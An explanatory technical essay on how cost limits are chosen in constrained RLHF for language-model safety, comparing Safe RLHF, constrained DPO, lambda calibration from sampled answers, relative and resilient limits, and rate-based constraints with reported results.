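Dai and colleagues write the constraint as E[c] + d ≤ 0, where d is an adjustable margin, so the cost limit is τ = −d. They introduce d to control how often the model gives harmful answers. A larger margin pushes the average cost further below zero and should make harmful answers less frequent.

They ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. In each round they sampled answers from the latest model, had annotators label and rank them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model again.

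| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit τ | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |
| Cost model's accuracy on comparisons | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Weight of the penalty on large scores | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

They give no reason for lowering the limit after the first round, or for choosing −3. One likely reason is that the first round had already moved most answers below zero, so a limit of 0 would have constrained the model little. The 5% figure would also make −3 a sensible target if the costs were calibrated. But each round had its own cost model, so the two limits of −3 may not require the same level of safety.

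Zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers only approximately. In the first round, about 1 test answer in 23 fell on the wrong side, compared with about 1 in 7 in the later rounds. The later answers were probably harder to classify. From the second round on, researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and some of the resulting failures combined a refusal with harmful content. For example, the model from the first round declined to name an ideal murder weapon but then discussed which weapons might suit.

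Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Dai and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings from people's pairwise choices. The final model gained 364 points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

### What the results show about the choice of limit

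These results show that training with a labelled cost model and limits at or below zero can make a model much safer without making it less helpful, but not that 0 or −3 was a good choice of limit. Dai and colleagues report no set of runs that differ only in the limit, d. Harmful answers became rarer as the limit fell, but the prompts, both scoring models and several training settings changed too. For example, the weight on imitating the original instruction data fell from 8 to 2 and then to 1.

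The comparison with seven fixed weights doesn't fill this gap. In theory each fixed weight corresponds to some limit, so the seven runs indirectly test a range of limits, and the poor results at both ends suggest that very loose and very strict limits are bad choices. But Dai and colleagues report how often those models beat Alpaca-7B, not their average costs, so readers can't tell which limits the weights correspond to.

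In another experiment, the researchers replaced the cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier, which is also zero when an answer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Harmlessness then improved much less. This suggests that comparisons add useful information about how harmful an answer is, and that a meaningful zero is not enough by itself. Training a classifier does little to separate mildly harmful answers from severely harmful ones if annotators would call both unsafe. But without the safety labels, the researchers had no boundary from which to adjust λ, and their method reduced to training with a fixed weight.

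### Zero as a convention

Later work often kept the limit of zero but changed the training algorithm. Several of the new methods build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without reinforcement learning. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured relative to the reference policy's.

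Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, combined DPO with a multiplier λ and a cost limit of 0. They used published reward and cost models to score both answers in each training pair by r − λc, where r is the reward and c is the cost. They labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred and trained the language model on the relabelled pairs with DPO. They then estimated the model's average cost from four answers to each of 1,000 prompts, adjusted λ, and repeated the process. Among the resulting models that met the limit, they kept the one with the highest average reward.

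The multiplier λ levelled off at about 0.4. On test prompts, the selected model had an average reward of 4.26 and an average cost of −0.58, while a version with λ at 1 had a reward of 2.90 and a cost of −9.47. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the selected model gave more harmful answers than the version with λ at 1. When asked how to smuggle goods across a border, the selected model described finding an unwatched route and hiding the goods from customs, while the other version explained permits and customs declarations.

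The selected model still met the limit because its costs varied widely, and safe answers offset harmful ones in the average. A limit of −9 would have ruled it out in favor of the safer version. The choice of zero therefore determined which model the method produced, and Liu and colleagues give no separate argument for that choice.

They also measured the model from the first round of Safe RLHF, which had trained with a limit of 0, and found an average cost of −11.64. The test prompts differed from the training prompts, so this doesn't prove that the model finished training that far below its limit. But it means the first-round model's safety is weak evidence about how a model behaves when its average cost is close to zero.

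Du and colleagues set the limit to 0 in their theory for simplicity, but they chose 1.495 for their experiments after trying four values. These runs started from a model they had already trained with λ fixed at 2, and adjusted λ for 20 more steps. The table shows the average scores on test prompts, with the sign of their harmlessness score reversed to give a cost. The last row is a separate run without a limit.

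| Setting | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| Limit of 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| Limit of 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| Limit of 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |
| λ fixed at 3 | −10.60 | 0.14 |

As expected, looser limits gave higher costs and higher rewards, but the changes were surprisingly large. Raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 increased the average reward by 5.7 points. Much of this could be noise, because each run had only 20 steps of 16 prompts and the researchers reported one result per limit. We also can't tell from the average costs whether the runs met their limits, because the researchers adjusted λ with one published cost model and measured test costs with another.

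In the last row, where λ was fixed at 3, the model was both safer and more helpful than with the limit of 1.495 that Du and colleagues recommend. Yet elsewhere they report that adjusting λ improved performance significantly. The sweep is therefore reasonable evidence about the direction of the effect, but poor evidence about which limit is best.

A limit of 1.495 also has little to do with the anchor. Under Du and colleagues' assumption about labels, people would call an answer with that cost unsafe about 82% of the time. They chose the limit because they liked the resulting balance of scores, not for its meaning, so it is a tuning parameter much like a hand-set weight.

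Chittepu and colleagues also used nonzero limits, but they did so because they trained their cost models on comparisons alone, which gave zero no special meaning. They based the limits on each starting model's own costs, using −4 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, another small open model. For Llama, a limit of 0 would have had no effect, because the average cost was already well below it without a penalty. Their Llama sweep is the cleaner of the two recent sweeps because only the limit changes. But it involves no retraining, and their tests of answer quality varied λ directly instead of the limit.

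### Whether zero stays in place

The case for a limit of zero assumes that an answer with a cost of zero is still equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) test this most directly in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They sampled 1,000 prompts from their own test set, generated answers with a Safe RLHF model, and scored the answers with both Safe RLHF's cost model and their own. Human experts also reviewed the answers.

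Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 of the 1,000 answers as safe, and the experts agreed on 86 of these. The new model classified 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The two models were therefore about equally reliable when they classified an answer as safe (91% in both cases). However, the experts considered safe at least 628 (69%) of the 906 answers that Safe RLHF's model classified as unsafe. On these prompts, its boundary was therefore far from the point where an answer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

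Some of these errors seem to occur because the boundary at zero is slightly too low. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer recommends calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored that answer 0.80. It scored a refusal to help someone obtain government secrets 0.70. If these are raw costs, both are just above zero on a scale where Liu and colleagues found typical spreads of 10 to 20 points. If Pandit and colleagues converted them to probabilities, the raw costs would be about 1.4 and 0.8, still close to zero. Either way, a moderately higher cutoff would correct both errors.

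Pandit and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the cost model reacts to alarming words such as "dangerous" and "unethical", even in a refusal. This fits both examples and the model's poor result on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful. On Safe RLHF's answers to these prompts, the cost model scored 0.07 out of 1, compared with 0.89 for the human verdicts.

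The other explanation is that the comparisons outweigh the labels. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but have only five labels. Suppose all five answers are safe and their costs start at 0. The most harmful of the five is the worse answer in four comparisons. The slope of the loss at that point is 0.5, so each of these comparisons pushes the answer's cost up by 0.5, for a total upward push of 2. If its label counts once, the label pushes the cost down by only 0.5, so the answer's cost rises above zero even though it is safe.

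This argument doesn't apply to the loss as Dai and colleagues wrote it. Their loss includes both answers' labels for every pair, so the most harmful answer's label also counts four times, and the upward and downward forces on its cost balance at 2 each. As the other four costs fall below zero, the upward force on the fifth weakens and it falls too. When the labels agree with the rankings and the network can fit each answer, this loss pushes no safe answer above zero. Contradictory annotations and imperfect networks can still cause errors, but having more answers per prompt doesn't reduce the labels' weight.

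Pandit and colleagues dropped the comparisons and trained their cost model as a classifier on 2,500 labelled answers. When people compared answers to 1,172 prompts, their language model beat Safe RLHF's 59% of the time on harmlessness, counting ties as half a win, and 54% on helpfulness. This seems to conflict with Dai and colleagues' finding that a classifier makes a poor cost model. However, Pandit and colleagues also used different safety data and replaced the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty, so their result doesn't show whether comparisons help.

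Their labelling rule also differed. They labelled any answer unsafe if it contained information that could assist misuse, whatever the user's intent, but deliberately included safe answers with sensitive terms. Under the rule of Dai and colleagues, an answer about a controversial political topic could be unsafe even if it contained nothing open to misuse. Some of the disagreement between the two cost models may therefore reflect different definitions of safety rather than mistakes.

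Definitions also change within one line of research. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a successor dataset from an overlapping team, replaced the 14 categories with 19. The new list includes copyright issues and environmental damage but has no category for controversial topics. The answers came from newer models, and people and AI systems now labelled them together. The labels are still +1 and −1, so a cost model trained on them still has its boundary at zero. But an answer that reproduces a copyrighted text could fall below zero under the old rule and above it under the new one.

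Ji and colleagues ran several safety filters on their data. Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, caught 59% of the answers they had labeled unsafe, and its successor caught 87%. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 5%, although 96% of the answers it flagged were unsafe by their labels. These gaps partly reflect the filters' abilities and intended uses, but they are too large for all systems to share the same boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

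The point where cost equals zero can also move when the rule stays the same but the mix of data changes. Suppose a type of ambiguous answer makes up 10% of the unsafe answers and 10% of the safe ones. If the training data are half safe and half unsafe, an answer of this type is equally likely to have either label, and a well-fitted classifier gives it a cost of 0. If only one answer in five is unsafe, the odds that an answer of this type is unsafe fall to 1 to 4, and its cost becomes log(1/4), or about −1.39. A policy that gives such answers now meets a limit of 0 easily. Clear cases hardly depend on the mix, so the shift mainly affects answers near the boundary, which a limit of 0 is supposed to separate.

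Dai and colleagues' data could have shifted in this way. Alpaca-7B's answers were split almost evenly around zero, but each later cost model learned from a safer language model's answers to a new mixture of prompts.

A developer can check for such shifts without retraining the cost model. People label a new sample of the current model's answers, and the developer finds the cost at which safe and unsafe labels are equally common. In the test by Pandit and colleagues, that point would have been well above zero, so a limit of zero was stricter than the actual boundary between safe and unsafe answers. If the share of unsafe training data fell, the point could lie below zero, and the same limit would be too loose.

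## Limits set relative to the starting model

A developer can set a limit without locating the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. The developer samples answers from the starting model (the reference policy), scores them with the reward and cost models, and chooses the limit based on those scores. This requires no safety labels, ground-truth evaluation or exploratory training runs.

This measurement also reveals limits that would have no effect or that no policy could meet. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a limit of −3 had no effect and a limit of −5 was infeasible. A developer could not have learned either fact from the cost model alone, because both depend on the answers Llama tends to give. The measurement is therefore worth making even if the developer prefers a particular limit for other reasons.

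Sometimes the developer's goal is itself relative. A company replacing a deployed model can explain why the new one should be no more harmful than the old one much more easily than it can explain why the average cost should be −4.

### Requiring a stated improvement

Huang and colleagues require the trained policy to improve on the reference policy's average safety by a margin b. In terms of cost, the constraint is

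$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(x,y)] \ge b$$

Requiring the policy's average cost to be at least a margin b below the reference policy's is the same as setting a cost limit of τ = E_ref[c] − b. If the reference policy's average cost is 2 and the margin is 3, the limit is −1. The training problem doesn't change, but the developer now specifies the size of the improvement, and any constant offset in the cost model cancels out.

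The same cancellation lets a developer work without a cost model. The developer can use DPO to train a copy of the model on safety comparisons alone. In theory, β times the log of the ratio between the copy's probability for an answer and the reference policy's probability equals the answer's safety score minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant is unknown, so an absolute limit would be meaningless, but it cancels when two policies are compared on the same prompts. Huang and colleagues tested a version of their method that works this way, and it did slightly worse than the version with separate scoring models, mainly because the log-probabilities predicted people's preferences less accurately.

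They tested how well measurements of the reference policy predict the result of training. They sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and scored them with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They used this one set of scores to calculate λ for each of eight margins, then trained a model with each λ and measured its improvement on test prompts.

| λ | Predicted improvement | Measured improvement (95% interval) |
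|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, and in the other two the trained model was safer than predicted. This is strong evidence that a developer can forecast the average cost before training, at least for a model of this size and prompts like those used for calibration. Each training run took about 15 hours on one GPU, so a forecast that replaces several runs saves a lot of time.

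The first row shows that a margin of zero can constrain training. With λ at 0.10, the model became more harmful than it was at the start, because training for helpfulness also made harmful answers more likely. Keeping the average cost at its starting level required a λ of roughly 0.35.

The predictions and measurements rely on the same cost model, so their agreement doesn't show that people would find the trained models safer by the same amount. In GPT-4 Turbo's comparisons, a higher λ did give safer but less helpful answers, as expected. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the true improvement falls short of the margin by at most an amount proportional to the cost model's error. They measure that error on gaps between the reference policy's answers, so the measure may miss mistakes on answers that become common only after training.

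### Calculating λ from sampled answers

Chittepu and colleagues use the same theory to choose among sampled answers instead of retraining the model. They call their method Lagrangian Reward Augmentation. It starts from the dual function, which gives the highest value that the Lagrangian can reach at each λ:

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right] + \lambda\tau$$

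Every average in this formula is over the reference policy's answers, so the developer can estimate g from one batch of scored samples. The right λ is the one that minimizes g. The slope of g is

$$g'(\lambda) = \tau - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c(x,y)]$$

where π_λ is the reweighted reference policy for that λ. The slope is negative while the average cost is above the limit and positive once it is below. Since raising λ never raises the average cost, the slope never falls, and a binary search can find the point where it crosses zero.

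Suppose one prompt has three sampled answers with rewards 2, 1 and 0 and costs 1, −1 and −2, and that β is 1 and the cost limit is −0.5. For any λ, each answer gets a weight proportional to exp(r − λc), and the weighted average of the costs is the predicted cost. The predicted cost is 0.24 when λ is 0, too high, and −1.11 when λ is 1, lower than necessary. At the midpoint, 0.5, it is −0.47, still slightly too high, so the search moves to 0.75, where it is −0.82, and then back towards 0.5. Each step reuses the same three scored answers and halves the remaining range, so ten steps would narrow a range of 20 to about 0.02.

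Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. To allow for differences between these prompts and the ones a deployed model would receive, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting values of λ. This took about two minutes. The high percentile is deliberately cautious, since a λ that is slightly too high still meets the limit and reduces helpfulness only a little.

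They also prove that the estimate of λ approaches the right value as the numbers of prompts and answers grow, but the bound is far too loose to show how many samples are enough, so the experiments are a better guide. If combined scores can reach five times β, the bound includes a term of about 240 million times the largest cost, divided by the square root of the number of answers per prompt.

### Sweeping the limit

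Chittepu and colleagues set a stricter cost limit for Llama (−4) than for Qwen (0.8) because Llama's average cost was already low after instruction tuning. The calibrated λ was about 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen. A developer could not have guessed from the limits alone that Qwen would have the higher λ, since its limit looked looser.

To support the choice of −4, they repeated the calibration for Llama at eight limits, each time selecting the best of 20 answers to every prompt.

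| Cost limit τ | Average cost of selected answers | Calibrated λ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3.503 | 0 |
| −3 | −3.503 | 0 |
| −3.5 | −3.641 | 0.066 |
| −3.75 | −3.887 | 0.266 |
| −4 | −4.131 | 0.605 |
| −4.25 | −4.376 | 1.662 |
| −4.5 | −4.519 | 17.373 |
| −5 | – | Infeasible |

The selected answers met every feasible limit, usually with about 0.13 to spare. At the limit of −3.5, λ was above zero even though the answers met the limit without any penalty. The cautious choice of λ probably explains some of this. Another likely reason is that picking the best of 20 answers only approximates the theory's reweighted policy, which gives every answer some probability.

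λ jumps between limits of −4.25 and −4.5 because raising it has little effect once the likely answers hardly differ in cost. Raising λ from 0 to 0.066 lowered the average cost by about 2.1 per unit of λ. Raising it from 1.66 to 17.4 lowered the average cost by about 0.009 per unit, because for most prompts the selected answer was probably already the safest of the 20, or close to it.

A limit of −5 is infeasible for a similar reason. Even choosing the safest of the 20 answers to every prompt apparently leaves the average above −5, and no selection method can do better. The lowest achievable average therefore depends on the number of samples as well as the model. It would probably be lower with 200 answers per prompt, and retraining could make common some safe answers that are now too rare to appear in the sample. This evidence therefore doesn't show that −5 is impossible for a developer who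 plans to retrain the model.

The value of λ is also very uncertain near the floor. An error of 0.05 in the estimated average cost would change λ by about 0.07 near a limit of −4, but by about 5 near −4.5. Huang and colleagues also found that their estimates of λ were too high with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, especially for large margins, while about 600 prompts were enough. A small sample probably misses rare answers that are both safe and helpful, so λ has to rise further to reach the same average cost. Twenty answers is therefore few for setting λ for retraining, but this is less of a problem when choosing among 20 answers. Chittepu and colleagues advise selecting from at least as many answers as the calibration used. With fewer, the calibrated λ would be too aggressive.

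### What happens on either side of the calibrated λ

Chittepu and colleagues also varied λ directly on test prompts. For both Llama and Qwen, they report that values below the calibrated λ broke the limit, while values above it met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. They repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B and found that the calibrated λ again met the limit.

The sweep suggests that the calibrated λ is slightly higher than needed to meet the limit. For Llama, the selected answers had an average cost of −4.13 at a λ of 0.605 and −3.89 at 0.266. By interpolation, a λ of about 0.42 would have met the limit of −4 and kept slightly more helpfulness.

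Separately trained reward and cost models scored Llama's answers to 1,024 test prompts. Without a penalty, the answers scored as highly harmful. Raising λ from 0.6 to 2.0 made them less helpful but only a little less harmful. Chittepu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the calibrated λ of 0.6 is optimal. It is optimal for a limit of −4, but a developer who had chosen −4.25 would have needed a λ of about 1.7. The test shows that the calibration finds the right λ for a given limit, but not whether the limit was a good one.

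GPT-4o-mini's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness may not fully explain why its ratings hardly changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues also tested methods that steer the model at each word, and for those methods GPT-4o-mini rated the answers as more harmless when λ was higher. So it can detect changes in safety, at least when they are large.

Selecting among 20 answers may have made only a small difference. In the sweep, raising λ from 0 to 0.6 lowered the average cost by 0.63. If the cost model's scores are well calibrated, people shown two answers whose costs differed by that much would pick the higher-cost one as more harmful only about 65% of the time. Human ratings of the selected answers would help settle which explanation is right.

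### A target as a share of the possible gain

Latham and Moharrami measured both the starting score and the best achievable score. They used PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 74,000 comparisons for training and 7,000 for testing, and maximized safety subject to a reward target for helpfulness, the reverse of the usual roles. For each prompt, their policy assigned probabilities to the two answers in the dataset rather than writing a new one. The reference probabilities came from Alpaca-7B's likelihood for each answer, adjusted for length.

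The reference policy's average helpfulness score on the training prompts was −0.8867. Always choosing the answer with the higher helpfulness score would have given the highest possible average. Latham and Moharrami set the target 70% of the way from the reference policy's average to that maximum:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] + 0.7\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{best}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]\big) = -0.6473$$

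Here r is the helpfulness score. The target is 0.239 above the reference policy's average, so the maximum must be about −0.545.

Unlike a fixed margin, such a target is always feasible, and the remaining 30% of the gap keeps it away from the point where λ grows without bound. It also stays equally strict if someone doubles all the scores, while a margin of 0.239 would become half as strict. But the maximum is only this easy to calculate when the policy chooses from a short list of answers. For a model that writes freely, a developer would have to estimate the maximum, for instance from the best of many samples, and the estimate would depend on the number of samples.

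The trained policy averaged −0.6479 on the training prompts, 0.0006 below the target, and −0.6287 on the test prompts. Its average safety score also rose, from −1.90 to −1.60. Choosing between the given answers could therefore improve both qualities, and the reference policy was far from the best available tradeoff.

Latham and Moharrami say that the target isn't an externally calibrated minimum standard of welfare. They give no reason for choosing 70% over 50% or 90%. The result is good evidence that the optimization reached its target, but it can't show that 70% is enough helpfulness.

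### Faults that carry over from the starting model

A relative limit is looser when the starting model has a higher cost. In the two-answer example, the harmful answer A has a cost of 1 and the harmless answer B has a cost of −1. The table shows how often the policy may still give answer A under a margin of 0.5, and under a rule that closes 70% of the gap between the reference policy's cost and the lowest possible cost.

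| Reference policy gives A | Allowed with a margin of 0.5 | Allowed after closing 70% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 27% |
| 50% | 25% | 15% |
| 10% | Infeasible | 3% |

The fixed margin requires the smallest proportional improvement from the worst model and an impossible improvement from the safest one. Closing a share of the gap scales the required improvement to each model's starting point, but a model that starts out nine times as harmful as another may still end up nine times as harmful. If the developer can accept at most 5%, both rules fail for the first two models.

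Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers to about 53% of the evaluation prompts in Safe RLHF, so even a large improvement on it could leave a model too harmful to deploy. The average cost also doesn't show which faults remain. A model might achieve the required improvement by making mildly harmful answers harmless while continuing to give dangerous medical advice. And if the cost model fails to recognize some kind of harm, it will miss that harm in both the reference policy and the trained one.

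Cost can also build up over repeated training if each version's limit is set relative to the previous version. Suppose a developer lets average cost rise by up to 0.2 with each new version in return for better helpfulness. After five versions, the cost could be 1.0 higher, even though every version passed its test. The developer can prevent this by using one fixed model as the reference for all later versions. This works best when that model already has an acceptable record in use, because the record is evidence that its level of harm is acceptable, which can't be judged from the scores alone.

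### Letting the price set the limit

A sweep suggests another way to choose the limit, which is to tighten it until further gains in safety would sacrifice too much reward. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro turn this into a training method in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their algorithm starts from a provisional limit, which may be infeasible, and relaxes it subject to a penalty that the user defines. The idea came from supervised learning, where Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon's *Resilient Constrained Learning* (2023) proposed adapting requirements that a developer can't specify accurately beforehand.

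Let τ₀ be the provisional cost limit, s the amount of relaxation and h(s) the charge for it. With J(π) as the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty, the problem for a language model would be

$$\max_{\pi,\, s}\; J(\pi) - h(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(x,y)] \le \tau_0 + s$$

Relaxing the limit slightly raises the best achievable J at the rate λ and raises the charge at the rate h′(s). It is worth relaxing further as long as λ is larger. The limit therefore settles where

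$$h'(s) = \lambda$$

Ding and colleagues call this point a resilient equilibrium. They prove that one exists under mild conditions and is unique if the charge is strictly convex, meaning that each further unit of relaxation adds more to the charge than the last.

In the two-answer example, with a provisional limit of −0.5 and a penalty of s² for relaxing it by s, the limit settles at 0. The relaxation there is 0.5, so the marginal penalty is 1, which equals λ. If the user doubles the penalty to 2s², the limit settles at about −0.2, and the policy gives the harmful answer 40% of the time instead of 50%. The method can also repair an infeasible limit. With the original penalty, a provisional limit of −1.2 relaxes to about −0.45.

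This method is useful when nobody knows which limits are feasible, especially if there are several and relaxing one does much less harm than relaxing another. Ding and colleagues give the example of combining many people's preferences, where the right threshold for each is unknown. But they developed and tested the method for general sequential decision problems such as robot monitoring, so its value for language models is still theoretical.

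The user also has to decide how heavily to penalize harm. If the penalty is a constant k per unit, then h′(s) = k and the limit settles where λ = k, as long as the policy would otherwise exceed the provisional limit. This is the same as training with a fixed weight of k, which thresholds were meant to replace. A penalty that rises steeply behaves more like a hard limit. Between these two extremes, the user chooses a curve instead of a single number, which is more flexible but requires more judgments.

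A sweep also doesn't measure how much harm remains at a given limit. For Llama, the reward lost per unit of added safety rises sharply near −4.5 because few safer answers remain among the 20 sampled. A safe model and a dangerous one could have curves of the same shape. If making the model safer would sacrifice a lot of reward, the developer might reasonably accept the current level of safety, but might also conclude that the model needs different training or shouldn't be released.

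Values of λ can at least be put in terms that people can judge. If both scoring models are well calibrated, a gap of 2 points in cost means that people would pick the higher-cost answer as more harmful about 88% of the time. At a λ of 0.6, that gap offsets 1.2 points of reward, a difference at which people would prefer the higher-reward answer for helpfulness about 77% of the time. At a λ of 17.4, a gap of 0.1 in cost, which people would barely notice, offsets 1.74 points of reward, or an 85% preference. Most developers would probably reject the second trade-off, which makes −4.5 look like a poor limit for this selection method. The first is harder to judge, but a developer could show annotators pairs of answers with that trade-off and ask which they would rather the model gave.

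## Limits on something other than an average model score

Suppose that 90% of a model's answers have a cost of −4 and the other 10% are harmful, with a cost of +6. The average cost is −3. A second model whose answers all have a cost of −3 has the same average but gives no harmful answers. Both models therefore meet exactly the same limits on average cost.

A serious objection to the cost limits in Safe RLHF and most later work is that they apply to average cost, while harm happens in single answers. A very safe reply to one user doesn't undo dangerous advice to another. Yet training can meet the limit by lowering the cost of answers that were already safe, perhaps by adding warnings, without changing the harmful ones. The further the cost of safe answers falls below zero, the more harmful answers the limit allows. If safe answers cost −10 and harmful ones +6, a limit of −3 allows up to 44%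 of answers to be harmful.

The models in this table all have an average cost of −3.

| Costs of the model's answers | Share of harmful answers | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All at −3 | 0% | −3 |
| 99% at −3.2, 1% at +16.8 | 1% | −1.2 |
| 90% at −4, 10% at +6 | 10% | +6 |
| 56% at −10, 44% at +6 | 44% | +6 |

Du and colleagues note that a limit on every answer's cost would be hard to enforce with a neural network. But there are options between limiting every answer and limiting the average.

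### Limiting a rate that can be counted

The simplest alternative is to limit the share of harmful answers. Give each answer a score of 1 if its cost is above zero and 0 otherwise. The average of this score is the share of harmful answers, so the constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{c(x,y) > 0\}\big] \le \tau$$

and the threshold τ is a percentage. The constraint is still an average of a score, so the Lagrangian theory applies unchanged. On a single prompt, the optimal policy divides the odds of a harmful answer by exp(λ/β). If plain RLHF would give a harmful answer 10% of the time and the limit is 1%, the odds have to fall from 1/9 to 1/99, a factor of 11, so λ is β log 11, or about 2.4β.

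Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proposed thresholds of this kind for training video game characters. They noted that earlier researchers had needed a run without constraints to learn the typical range of a cost before choosing a threshold. A designer can set a threshold on a rate without such a run, because a rate always lies between 0 and 1 and the designer knows what it means.

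They also showed that hand-set weights can fail when there are several requirements. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy up 99% of the time. The researchers tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, every weight produced a policy that met it, and many of these policies also performed well on the main task. With the lava requirement added, only 2 of 49 combinations produced a policy that met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. The grid was coarse, so good weights may exist between its points, but few developers would want to run 343 experiments and then refine the grid. These results support using thresholds in general as much as they support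 using limits on rates.

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) applied rate constraints to language models. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They rewarded short answers and set thresholds on three other scores: whether the answer was correct, whether it followed the required format, and whether the final answer was a valid integer. Without the correctness threshold, the model could shorten its answers by not solving the problems.

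The researchers required 99% of answers to follow the format and 99% to contain a valid integer. They set a different correctness target for each model size to avoid targets the model couldn't reach. The table compares their method with GDPO, an earlier method for training on several rewards.

| Model size | Correctness target | Correctness on test problems | GDPO's correctness | Average length (GDPO's in brackets) |
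|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 75% | 71.2% | 62.9% | 293 tokens (297) |
| 3B | 90% | 80.2% | 77.0% | 350 tokens (330) |
| 7B | 95% | 88.7% | 76.8% | 257 tokens (127) |

The constrained models solved more problems at every size. The largest gain, from 76.8% to 88.7%, is the hardest to interpret, because GDPO's answers were half as long and different reward weights might have made them longer and more accurate. The gains of about 8 and 3 points at the two smaller sizes are easier to interpret because the answers were similar in length. The thresholds alone didn't produce the gains, since a variant that used the same thresholds but normalized the combined score, instead of each score separately, reached only 73.1% at 7B.

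The models met all the thresholds on the training problems but missed every correctness target on the test problems. The 3B model was allowed to get 10% of problems wrong and got about 20% wrong, a shift Girgis and colleagues call small. If the threshold had been a limit on harmful answers, a developer would have deployed a model that gave them about twice as often as intended. A limit on a rate is easy to interpret, but someone still has to check on fresh data that the model meets it.

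Choosing a feasible rate is also difficult. The researchers list this as an open problem and warn that one infeasible constraint can stall progress on all the others. They found that rates work better than absolute prohibitions. In a driving experiment, they compared a reward that fell to zero after any serious violation with separate targets of 99% for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. On ordinary test scenes, the overall driving score fell from 0.651 to 0.612 with the zeroed reward and rose to 0.774 with the separate targets. A reward of zero for every kind of failure gives the model little information about how to improve. The model trained with separate targets still stayed on the drivable area in only 92.8% of those scenes, below the 99% target.

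Adjusting a system on held-out data after training can help close the gap between training and testing. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system that chooses between the answers of a cheap model and an expensive one. The system may return several answers, and the developer sets how often they must include the correct one, in this case 80% or 90% of the time. Questions that neither model can answer count as successes. After training, the researchers use held-out questions to set the cutoff for which answers the system keeps. The method met the required rate and lowered costs by up to 30% compared with other approaches. A model that writes a single answer has no such cutoff to adjust, so this remedy doesn't carry over directly to limits on harm.

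The main problem with counted rates is that they depend on the accuracy of whatever does the counting. A program can check arithmetic, but detecting harm requires a classifier, and its errors distort the rate. Pandit and colleagues trained their classifier on Safe RLHF's training data and tested it on 1,000 answers that already had safety labels. It wrongly flagged 22 of the 466 safe answers and missed 8 of the 534 unsafe ones. That is good accuracy, but a measured rate of 10% would still correspond to a true rate of about 5.6%, and a perfectly safe policy would appear to give harmful answers 4.7% of the time. A developer who set a limit of 1% could meet it only by training the model to avoid false alarms, for instance by avoiding sensitive topics.

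Safe RLHF's own cost model wrongly flagged 422 of the same 466 safe answers. With that error rate, a perfectly safe policy would appear harmful 91% of the time, so almost any limit on the rate of harmful answers would be infeasible. Dai and colleagues had reported much higher accuracy for their cost models, and it isn't clear why the results differ so much.

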